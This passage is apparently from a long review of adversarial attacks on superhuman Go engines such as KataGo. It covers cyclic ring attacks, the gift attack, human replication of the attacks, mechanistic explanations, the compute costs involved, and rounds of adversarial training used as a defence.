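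To separate the two effects, a Go expert on the team picked ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary at 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. Searching these positions for longer corrected the misjudgement in many cases. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of them at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000.

However, the adversary's play also changes when the victim searches more. In 25 of the adversary's wins against a victim with little search, an average of 6.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture. In 25 wins against a victim using ten million visits, the average was 8.4. Each extra move gives the search many more sequences to look through before the danger shows up. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and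 it chose a losing move in all five.

### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time, called approximate best response. Fixing the opponent turns a two-player game into a problem for a single learner, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the strategy that wins most against that opponent. Like Wang and colleagues, they combined this with a search that models the opponent's replies. Their version also handles games such as poker, where it must infer what hidden cards the opponent may hold from their play so far.

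The researchers also tested the method in seven small games where they could compute the true best response to a set of imperfect strategies. The method found between 95% and almost 100% of the possible gain. Nobody can run this check in Go, because the true best response there can't be computed.

Two copies of AlphaZero tested in Go differed in how their value networks were trained. The stronger copy won about 77% of the games between them, a lead of 207 Elo points. But it lost about 40% of its games to an adversary trained against it, compared with about 20% for the weaker copy. A developer who chose between them by head-to-head results would have picked the more exploitable one.

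These adversaries trained from the start against AlphaZero with 800 visits. Timbers and colleagues then added a curriculum that began at 1 visit and rose to 800, and report that this brought the adversary's results to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. On either reading, the earlier figures reflected the limits of the attack more than AlphaZero's robustness.

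### Adding meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues looked for bad positions directly, without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, such as one deep inside territory the other player already controls. A strong version of KataGo with 800 visits was the examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 0.1. The attack succeeded if the engine under test had played well in the original position but now chose a move that lowered its chances by at least 0.5.

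A game contains about 600,000 such altered positions, far too many for the examiner to check. Lan and colleagues avoided most of this work by using an inequality. Suppose they want positions where the tested engine's value estimate is wrong by at least 0.5. The extra stones move the examiner's estimate by at most 0.1, so the tested engine's new estimate must be at least 0.4 away from the examiner's original one. This check takes one run of the tested engine and eliminated more than 99% of the candidates.

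When KataGo played without search, adding two stones was enough to make it play a losing move in 92% of games. With 50 visits, it played a losing move in 13 of 19 games and made a badly wrong value estimate in 11 of 19. The paper's abstract gives the second figure, 58%, as the rate of losing moves. Fifty visits is a low setting, and it is unclear whether KataGo is superhuman at that level.

Three amateurs checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. They could confirm every mistake made by engines without search. Mistakes made by engines with search were harder to see, and the amateurs could confirm only 70% of them.

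Stronger engines were not always harder to fool. KataGo beat Leela Zero, another Go engine, in more than 99% of games, yet its value estimates were easier to corrupt than Leela Zero's. Its choice of moves was harder to corrupt.

Wang and colleagues criticise the setup because the attacker gets to place a stone for the victim. KataGo's network also takes the most recent moves as input, so the altered position implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move, which it would rarely do. Lan and colleagues' own results partly support this criticism. When they averaged the policy over two orderings of the recent moves, the attack's success rate against KataGo without search fell from 84% to 58% with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two. The odd move history therefore accounted for part of the effect, but most of it remained.

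They also say they had no way to steer an engine into the positions they found. Their method can test thousands of positions without training anything, and it gives examples that a person can check. But only an attack like Wang and colleagues' shows that an opponent can reach a bad position by legal play against an engine that is trying to win.

### Why years of public use had not exposed the flaw

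People who play against KataGo mostly try to play well, but the cyclic attack requires playing badly for a long time, which leaves the adversary far behind for most of the game. In one game the team analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10, and KataGo could still have saved its ring until move 189. A player who began a similar attack by accident would probably have given up long before then. Anyone reviewing the game with KataGo would have seen it rate the plan as hopeless, because the review would have used the same network.

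Large rings are so rare that even a very large number of ordinary games contains few chances to see the mistake. The adversary needed about a million games to learn to produce these rings reliably, which would take a person playing ten games a day 277 years.

Developers already knew that Go engines had blind spots, and KataGo included fixes for some that people had noticed. It had a special input for ladders, long chases across the board that neural networks often misread, and it trained on many variations of the flying dagger opening. Before the project began, team member Michael Dennis had built a position by hand in which Black wins with a very simple strategy. When KataGo played both sides from that position, it lost 40% of the games as Black. The position would never come up in a real game, but it was one of the reasons the team thought an attack might be possible. The team did not know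 about the problem with rings until their adversary found it.

### What decides whether a search finds anything

An attack that fails may just be a bad attack, and the success of this one depended on several choices. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after the first adversary, they would have found only a flaw that disappears at 32 visits. Training tends to settle on the easiest way to win, so they had to block that first method before training produced an adversary that exploited a more serious flaw.

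The starting point also matters. In another run against the patched engine, the team started the adversary from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random parameters. It learned to create a seki, a stand-off in which whoever moves first loses their stones. The right move is to pass, but the patch forbids this, so the patched engine had to play and lost the stones. This adversary lost to the unpatched KataGo because the patch had caused the weakness. Training is partly random, so the starting point may not fully explain the different outcome, but the two runs show that an engine can have weaknesses that one successful attack doesn't reveal.

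Stopping an adversary's training too early can leave a weakness undiscovered. After about 220 million training steps, the cyclic adversary consistently beat the strongest network without search, mostly by capturing large groups that were not rings, but it won almost no games when the network used 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps it mainly captured rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. The team considered cancelling the run at one point but continued because they had idle graphics cards. A tester with half the budget could reasonably have reported that search protects KataGo.

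A poker example from Timbers and colleagues shows how misleading a weak search can be. Earlier researchers had attacked Slumbot, a strong poker program, with a simpler method called local best response. The method won 763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand when it could choose among 56 bet sizes at every stage, and 3,763 when it could only check or call in the first two rounds of betting. A perfect search could never gain from having fewer options, so the first result was a failure of the method. Both numbers are valid lower bounds on how much an opponent can win from Slumbot, but the second is nearly five times the first.

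Results for one version of an engine may not apply to another either. As the passing adversary became better at beating the strongest network, its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to about 22%. Someone who tested only the older network against that adversary would have seen the network win most of its games.

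## Why the engine misjudges encircling groups, and how people beat it by hand

The cyclic adversary wins in much the same way each time, so one game shows most of what goes wrong. Wang and colleagues analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black, with the patch against early passing and 1,600 visits per move.

### A cyclic win, move by move

The adversary, playing White, opens with weak and unusual moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.

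At move 20, White starts building a small group in one quarter of the board, with a two-by-two square of empty points inside it. Players normally count such a group as dead. If White plays on one of the four points to divide the space, Black takes the middle of the remaining three, and White can't make two eyes. On the rest of the board White stays close to the edge, so KataGo takes over the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it tends to ignore White's moves there.

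At move 74, White starts using the dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it builds a wall around the black stones in the top left. Those black stones link up into a ring, with White's dead group inside and White's wall outside.

At move 189, KataGo has its last chance to save the ring. One simple move would do so and win the game by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues judge that any human at KataGo's normal level would find the move trivially, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find it too. KataGo plays elsewhere, and the ring can no longer be saved. The game lasts another 109 moves, but KataGo is too far behind to recover.

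For most of a game like this, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99%. It then collapses, often just one move before White captures the ring, which is usually several moves too late. Wang and colleagues measured the error at each turn as −ln(p), where p is the probability KataGo gave the eventual winner. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's average error stayed well above its usual level in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. The adversary's estimates moved more slowly and were less confident.

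KataGo doesn't necessarily judge rings any better in the games it wins. In all ten that the team's Go expert looked at, the adversary had set up a ring or was one stone short of it. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but blundered. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. But a player with a big lead might make the same moves just to tidy up the board.

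Weaker play can even help the defender. At one stage of training, the adversary was improving against strong KataGo networks but getting worse against a very early checkpoint. The expert's explanation is that the early network, like human beginners, makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and some of them happen to save the group under attack.

### Evidence from inside the network

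KataGo's network processes a position in about forty main layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. To see where the misjudgement arises, Wang and colleagues compared activations in pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a complete ring. They broke the ring in the other position by swapping the colour of one or two stones or by moving a stone one space. They chose changes that didn't affect the best moves or the safety of any group, and that altered the score by at most one point.

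Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently, even though almost nothing that matters to the game had changed except the closed ring. This is strong evidence that the ring itself triggers the error.

The activations are harder to interpret. At layer 26, two or three channels differ strongly between the position with the ring and the one without, and no earlier layer shows a comparable pattern. The same channels stand out when the original network is compared, on the same position, with a later one that had trained on some ring positions. The difference is fainter if the ring is safe anyway, and it disappears in a control pair where the ring is already broken and the changed stone doesn't affect it.

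Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. They compared nine successive versions of the network, and the newest, which had trained on rings, was already starting to differ from the others around layer 16 and clearly differed by layers 21 and 22. They didn't test whether altering the channels would change KataGo's judgement, but they suggest this as a next step.

Another reason for caution is that the differences cover the whole board and their sign depends on whose turn it is. These channels may just encode the network's overall estimate of who is winning, in which case they would differ whenever that estimate changed, whatever the cause.

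### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer computes its output at a point from a small block of neighbouring points. Information about a distant stone has to pass from neighbour to neighbour over many layers. (The network also pools some information over the whole board, but a board-wide average doesn't show which liberties belong to which group.)

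To judge whether a group is safe, the network needs some idea of how many liberties it has. Wu thinks that training probably led it to pass running totals along the stones. In a simplified version, the message from stone u to its neighbour v is

m(u→v) = ℓ(u) + Σ m(w→u), summed over u's other neighbours w in the group

where ℓ(u) is the number of liberties next to u. Each stone then adds its own liberties to all the messages it receives. If the group branches like a tree, every message brings news from a separate part of it, and the total is right. (An empty point that touches two stones of the group would count twice, but Wu supposes that the network learns a local correction for that.)

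In a ring of stones, the messages travel round and return, so the same liberty is counted more than once. Suppose a ring of sixteen stones has a single liberty, which touches only one of them, and every message starts at zero. After sixteen steps, information about that liberty has gone all the way round in both directions, and the count at a stone elsewhere in the ring is two. After 32 steps it is four. The ring has only one liberty, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. If the ring is cut anywhere, the messages stop at the two ends and the count at every stone is one, which is correct.

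A method that worked for rings would have to record which liberties it had already counted. Wu compares the engine's error to a common bug in which code explores a graph without marking the nodes it has visited, which works on trees but fails on loops. The correct method would use more of the neural network's capacity and be harder to learn, and training gives little reward for it. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common but cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the news.

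The post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which some of a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports the explanation, since KataGo fails specifically when there is a large ring, whether most of its liberties are inside or outside. Wu had also edited many of the misjudged positions so that the inner group was still surrounded but the surrounding stones no longer formed a connected ring, and the error went away.

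These tests and those of Wang and colleagues both indicate that the ring is what matters. Decent evidence also suggests that rings were too rare in training. After KataGo's developers started a small fraction of self-play games from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions changed greatly within two months. The liberty-counting procedure is Wu's conjecture, offered "without explicit evidence or confirmation", and nobody has located it in the network. Wu was more than 70% confident in the broader claim that a convolutional design and a shortage of examples together explain most of the problem.

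It is unclear how much of the weakness comes from the network's design and how much from self-play, which isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. All the engines tested in that discussion combine the two, so comparing them doesn't settle the question. Another commenter pointed out that both could contribute. For example, the network might be unable to represent rings in general but able to learn to handle them in the top left corner. If an attacker then switched to the top right, the network could learn to handle rings there but forget what it had learned about the top left, and this cycle could continue indefinitely. Wu had no idea whether a transformer, which can relate distant points directly, would do better. Tseng and colleagues later trained one to find out.

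### How Kellin Pelrine beat the engines

People can exploit KataGo's weakness because the ring is a general plan, not a precise arrangement of stones that they would struggle to use. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned it from the adversary's game records. He is a strong amateur, at about 6 dan according to the LessWrong post, which is roughly equivalent to an international master in chess and well below a top professional.

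He starts by placing a small group where the engine will surround it. He then surrounds the engine's encircling stones, loosely at first, and removes their liberties. Meanwhile, he must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The post advises players not to be put off if they seem certain to lose the race on a count of liberties, because the engine will often play elsewhere instead of defending.

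He played his main series against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server. The project's page *Human games* lists this series and several other tests, all played without computer help.

| Opponent | Conditions | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Even games | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Bot given 3, 5 and 9 stones | Won every game |
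| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |

Pelrine won fourteen of fifteen games (93%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to over 99%). He also captured the encircling group in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

The trap can look natural, as it did in the game against KataGo at 100,000 visits. Pelrine had his inner group in place by move 36. At move 95 he reached a position where KataGo's best move was to fill the last gap in the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of its stones in the top right could escape.

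Pelrine won even when he played the attack imperfectly. In the nine-stone game, the bot had a head start that would let a top human beat practically any opponent. By move 141 Pelrine had surrounded the bot's ring, but his wall had so many defects that the attack would have failed against a competent human. The bot could easily have made two eyes or captured key stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

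Professionals had good reason not to try this kind of attack. In its report on Shin Jin-seo's match, 羊城晚报 observed that when an engine leaves an unsettled group alone, human opponents can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. That assumption is sensible in ordinary positions, but it would have led professionals to think the engine also had an answer when it neglected an encircling group.

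### Other engines have the same weakness

Wang and colleagues ran their adversary, without retraining it, against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Both engines won most of their games against KataGo limited to 128 visits, which the team estimates is already superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 12%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%, with an interval of roughly 1% to 8%).

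These win rates are low compared with the adversary's 97% against KataGo, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies and kept mispredicting its actual opponents' moves. In the LessWrong discussion, Tony Wang, the Go novice on the team, noted that anyone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would have a rating in the top 250. Luck or general skill is a poor explanation for the adversary's wins, because Wang can beat it and these wins also came from encircling groups.

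Wu expected an adversary trained against either engine to win consistently. He gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF and a third engine, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings. Different engines prefer different moves, which may make a ring easier or harder to set up, but Wu thought the adversary's lack of specific training was the more important reason for the low win rates.

Human players have had more success than the adversary at using the attack on other engines. Wang and colleagues report that people outside the team had used it against KataGo, and that players had also made it work against ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt. A person can change the plan when an engine doesn't reply as expected, whereas the adversary's model of its opponent never changes.

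### Ke Jie's remarks

Three years later, in August 2026, Ke Jie described the attack to a livestream audience, according to 三言财经 (2026) in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*. Ke, who played AlphaGo in 2017, said people could now beat the best engines by playing dumb. He said researchers had set a very weak AI against a strong one, and people then found that they could do the same. The player makes messy moves, the engine follows along, and the engine's position slowly dies. Ke said this works even after giving the engine nine stones, and that the player wins by finding a bug, not through greater skill.

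This matches Pelrine's results, but the strange moves have to produce a ring to work. The simple programs that had some success against the unpatched KataGo did badly against the patched version, even when it used no search.

Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time. Nobody has tested this, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo after that match and never released it. AlphaGo plausibly misjudged rings too, since many similar engines do. But misjudging a ring in a test position is weaker evidence than losing a game to one, and Ke would have had to get the attack right in three games under match conditions.

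### Are these engines still superhuman?

The LessWrong post argues in its title that there are probably no superhuman Go engines, though the use of "superhuman" is disputed. The first version said that Go had been "unsolved", and the author agreed to change it after readers objected that Go was never solved, because its result under perfect play has never been known.

One commenter objected that the achievement belongs mostly to a computer. Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary, whose training had taken a lot of computing power and free access to a copy of KataGo. The commenter thought it would be borderline to say that someone had beaten the chess champion Magnus Carlsen if that person had the same access to a perfect simulation of him and queried it millions of times.

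The author replied that this is ordinary preparation. Chess players use engines to study their opponents, and if they find a refutation of an opponent's favourite opening, the win still counts as theirs. Pelrine had no help during the games and had to adapt a general idea to each new position. The author also doubted that a generally poor player could exploit any weakness in Carlsen's play. A computer would surely find flaws in it, but probably only another elite grandmaster could use them.

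That last point seems right, though nobody can run the experiment on a human, but it is a point about reliability. KataGo still meets the usual definition of "superhuman", which covers only ordinary play, since even Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone handicap to beat it. The critics' best reply is that if "ordinary play" excludes every method that beats the engine, the claim that it is superhuman can never be proved wrong. Once an attack is public and people can carry it out unaided, a strong player might use it.

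The most informative test would be an even match between a current engine and a professional who is willing to use the attack. Shin apparently didn't use it, though he had plenty of incentive to. 观察者网 reported that he received 250 million won, including his playing fee, and a luxury car. He may have thought the attack would no longer work against KataGo's newer networks, which have trained on ring positions since December 2022, or he may not have wanted to win that way.

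## Testing whether a repaired engine is still beatable

David Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022. The network released the following May beat the original cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) without any search. The research team then trained the adversary further against the new network. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary then won 188 of 400 games (47%) when the network used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when it used 100,000. The attack still relied on a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner.

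### Why a repair needs a fresh attack

An adversary trained against the old engine has learned moves that led that engine into trouble. If a repair changes a few of the engine's replies, those moves may stop working even though the engine still misjudges many rings. A human attacker would notice and try something slightly different. To imitate that, a tester has to run an adaptive attack, in which the adversary learns from games against the repaired engine.

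An engine's exploitability is at least 0.5 minus its average score against any one opponent. The May 2023 network scored 0.941 against the old adversary, which gives a lower bound of −0.441. Because exploitability is never negative, this bound gives no information about the network's worst case.

Wang and colleagues' patch against early passing had likewise stopped the old attack completely, but not the next adversary they trained.

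Exploitability is an incomplete measure of reliability. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games, which gives a bound of 0.5 − 0.53 = −0.03, so the formula doesn't show that KataGo is exploitable. An adversary that played Go about as well as KataGo could get the same score. The result is worrying because this adversary wins with a plan that an amateur could easily stop, and a good measure of reliability should take that into account.

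### Three measures of reliability

Tseng and colleagues turned their three targets for a reliable engine into definitions that a tester can apply.

A thought experiment defines the goal of avoiding blunders that a human would avoid. An observer who knows how the game will end may pause it at any point and let a person of ordinary skill, who does not know the outcome, choose some of the engine's moves. The engine fails if that person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. In Go, the clearest case is turning a loss into a win.

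The observer chooses the moment because a person only needs to play better than the engine where it blunders, not in general. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can break up an attack by accident, but they lose this protection when they learn that the captures are unnecessary.

The definition also needs a fixed set of opponents. Without one, every engine would fail against a hypothetical opponent that is otherwise unbeatable but resigns whenever it detects that a human is helping. Tseng and colleagues limit the set to opponents that an attacker could train with gray-box access and a reasonable amount of computing power.

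The next measure is the cost of breaking the engine. For a required win rate w, it is

cost(A, w) = the least computing power that trains an opponent to beat A in at least a fraction w of games

where the opponent may use no more computing power per move than A does. A successful attack shows that the cost is at most what the attacker spent. Somebody else might do it for less, so experiments give only an upper limit. There is also a limit that needs no experiment. Repeating A's own training should produce an equally strong player, which would win half its games, so cost(A, 0.5) is at most the cost of training A. (An attacker who can read A's parameters can copy them and needs no training at all.) Tseng and colleagues therefore usually report the attack's cost as a share of the victim's.

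The last measure is how quickly extra search helps the victim. The victim plays against the adversary and against a copy of itself that always uses 512 visits, and it gets more and more visits against both. If it needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, search is not correcting the weakness efficiently.

According to an estimate on KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed is worth around 150 to 250 Elo points. Going from 512 visits to 4,096 is three doublings, or 450 to 750 points, so by this rough calculation a 512-visit copy should win only about 1% to 7% of its games against a 4,096-visit copy. By contrast, one of the adversaries described below won 75% of its games against a KataGo network with 4,096 visits.

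### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

Wu defended KataGo against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from handwritten positions that resembled it. Players online kept finding other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, so Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The rest of the training went on as before. Tseng and colleagues call this defence positional adversarial training.

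Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. By December 2023, KataGo had done 3.3 times as much defensive training as the May 2023 network. They took the adversary that had beaten the May network and trained it further, switching to newer KataGo versions as they came out. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. The researchers suspect that the defence had left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary had to settle on one that still worked.

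In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack, and from the gift attack described below. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games against the December network at 512 visits, won none of 200. Someone who only replayed the known attacks would have concluded that both problems were practically fixed.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the May 2024 network, again starting from the one that had beaten KataGo a year earlier. After 293 GPU-days (all such figures are for V100 cards), the new adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings were larger and more oblong than before. The team stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against a deeper search had come to require a lot of compute.

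This adversary also won 35% of games against the older December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary that had trained against that network for nearly four times as long. The December network was therefore more exploitable than the first test suggested.

Kellin Pelrine reproduced both attacks by hand against the December network. The attack with the fixed inner shape took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, while the large-ring attack worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

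### The gift attack

The gift attack is the only one in the study that doesn't use a ring. The team hoped to find a different kind of attack, so they trained it from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned to build rings.

The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier position. In this example, the engine plays White (O), and three neighbouring points lie in a row. Black stones surround the left and middle points, and white stones surround the right one.

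```
. O .    White has a stone on the middle point
O O .    White adds a second stone (the gift)
. . X    Black captures both
. O .    White's recapture would recreate the first line
```

The superko rule stops White from recapturing at once by playing in the middle. White must play elsewhere, and the board is arranged so that one of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. White could have avoided this by playing on the right-hand point to connect its stones. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the engine has no valid reason to offer the stones. Tseng and colleagues add that the move would gain nothing even without the superko rule.

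KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule does. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises. The exact form of the rule almost never affects which move is best, and similar shapes appear fairly often in real games in a different move order that makes them harmless. Training would then teach the network to ignore the rule in this shape, even in the rare case where the rule decides the game.

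That explanation fits the effect of search on the attack. The damage appears within two or three moves, so a somewhat deeper search finds it, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply above about 1,024 visits. Pelrine made the attack work against the engine at one visit but failed at 256 and 512. The engine has to search enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find the consequences. In a cyclic attack, the fatal mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, which makes it much harder to find by searching.

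The adversary used 600 visits against KataGo's 512, but its search doesn't explain its success. Without any search, it and two other adversaries that mainly worked at low visits still won between 13% and 29% of games.

At one point in training, this adversary dragged out many games with repeated captures until they reached the 900-move limit, when the program scored the board as it stood. The team worried that the adversary would learn to stop games in positions that looked won but weren't. They first counted games that reached the limit as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%, and then penalized them more than any ordinary loss, which cut it to zero.

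### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair leaves other weaknesses, the engine can be attacked and repaired repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues did this for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. Unlike Wu, they had the victim play directly against the adversary, in 18% of its training games. The rest were self-play, to preserve its ability to play normal Go.

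In every round, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, although it rarely reached 100%. It also kept its defences against earlier adversaries, probably because games from all previous rounds stayed in its training data.

The ninth adversary nevertheless won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had trained only against settings of up to 512 visits. Every adversary used a ring but varied its size, its position and the stones inside it, and the last one favoured a small diamond of stones in the middle. A person who could stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all, but the victim had to learn each variation more or less separately.

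The ninth adversary came from the same training sequence as the victim, so the team also tried two adversaries that had never played the earlier victims. One started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary and was trained with about 5% of the computing power used to train the victim. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

The adversary's method relies on the bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. This connection is normally secure because if the opponent plays one point in the gap, the defender can play the other. The adversary gets the victim to build a ring containing several of these joints, surrounds it, and threatens to split one. When the victim connects the joint, it fills one of its own last liberties, and the adversary captures the entire ring on the next move. The victim could have saved itself by capturing any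 of several attacking stones that had only one liberty left.

The other new adversary opens by passing several times before it builds its ring. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. When it passes as Black, White could pass too, ending the game and winning on komi, but a KataGo setting prevented this. With the setting off, the attack fails when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think an adversary trained with the setting off would probably have found some other cyclic attack.

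### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu had blamed the weakness partly on convolution. A vision transformer instead divides the board into small patches, and each layer can relate any patch directly to any other. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine with a 16-layer vision transformer, using only self-play games.

They first estimated its strength at 3,863 Elo with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had achieved (3,877), and 3,974 with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. It lost the first game against Ryan Li, who played the flying dagger opening. Unlike KataGo, the new engine hadn't trained on extra positions from this opening. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the next game and lost.

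Even the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against this engine at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine at that setting, and found this attack the easiest of the new ones to carry out.

The team built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. Wang and colleagues found the same sensitivity to a closed ring in convolutional networks.

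Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the other engines with this weakness all use it. Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play the likely cause, though they also mention deep learning in general. A much deeper transformer might still do better, but they doubt that a few more layers would help, because their transformer was just as easy to beat on a 13 by 13 board, where the network has less distance to cover.

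The network's design may still affect how often the engine fails. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), combined convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on a million human games. They started from positions in 24 recorded games where the cyclic adversary had already set up a ring, and played each position 30 times. The adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of the games and the combined one in 24%. Both networks had learned from the same human games, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But the adversary hadn't trained against either of them, and the May 2023 KataGo network had done even better against the same adversary before a retrained version of the adversary beat it. The combined design looks promising, but the experiment doesn't show how it would do against a new attack.

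### What the attacks cost

The table shows the computing power used to train each adversary as a share of the computing power used to train its victim. "All training" includes earlier versions of the adversary. "New training" counts only training after the team chose a starting point, and is calculated from the GPU-days that Tseng and colleagues report. Every adversary used 600 visits.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | All training | New training |
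|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (no defence) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022 (no defence) | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 4% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | 5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% | 3% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% | 3% |
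| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% | 0.7% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% | 4% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% | 4% |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic, opening passes | 512 | 91% | 9% | 0.7% |
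| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | 73% |

(The original attack costs 10% here and 14% in Wang and colleagues' estimate because Tseng and colleagues put the cost of training KataGo higher.)

Which of the last two columns matters more depends on whether the attacker already has an adversary to start from. Without one, the attacker has to do all the training. But adversaries are easy to store and reuse, and once one is available, the next attack requires only the new training. For the May 2024 network, that took 293 GPU-days, or about a month on ten graphics cards.

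Measuring an attack's compute as a share of the victim's training compute can also mislead. KataGo keeps training, so the share falls over time even if attacking it takes no less compute. The vision transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train, about a quarter of what the original cyclic adversary took, so the 467% is high mostly because the victim's training was so small. The 409 GPU-days of new training give a better idea of how hard it was to adapt the attack.

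### Where the defences helped

Finding the new attacks did take more computing power than attacking an undefended KataGo, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute that ran the project. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days in total, the one that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671, and the ninth adversary took 7,337. The bamboo-joint attack took only 1,401, but it hardly worked above 1,024 visits.

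Extra search also became more useful against some attacks. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of games to the original adversary even at ten million visits. The nine-round victim, with only 4,096 visits, won about 95% of games against each of the two adversaries from outside its own training sequence. But extra search still helped each victim less against its strongest adversary than against a 512-visit copy of itself.

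Defending against any one attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, the team spent 282 GPU-days training the victim and 5,114 training the adversaries, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, eight GPU-days were enough to defend against an adversary that had taken 273 to train. The team then spent 1,195 GPU-days finding the next adversary.

The victim also lost little of its ordinary strength. After nine rounds it was 107 Elo points weaker than the original network at 4,096 visits, but still more than 1,100 points above the best human rating. Its training also gave some protection against attacks it hadn't seen. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 KataGo won only 5% against the nine-round victim. KataGo's training on hand-written positions gave less protection. The ninth adversary won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits without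 having trained against it.

These results give some hope that training on enough different attacks could eventually work. To get there, Tseng and colleagues propose reducing the compute needed to find attacks and making engines learn more from each one. They also suggest training methods that maintain a population of strategies, and defences that update the engine while an attacker is still looking for a weakness.

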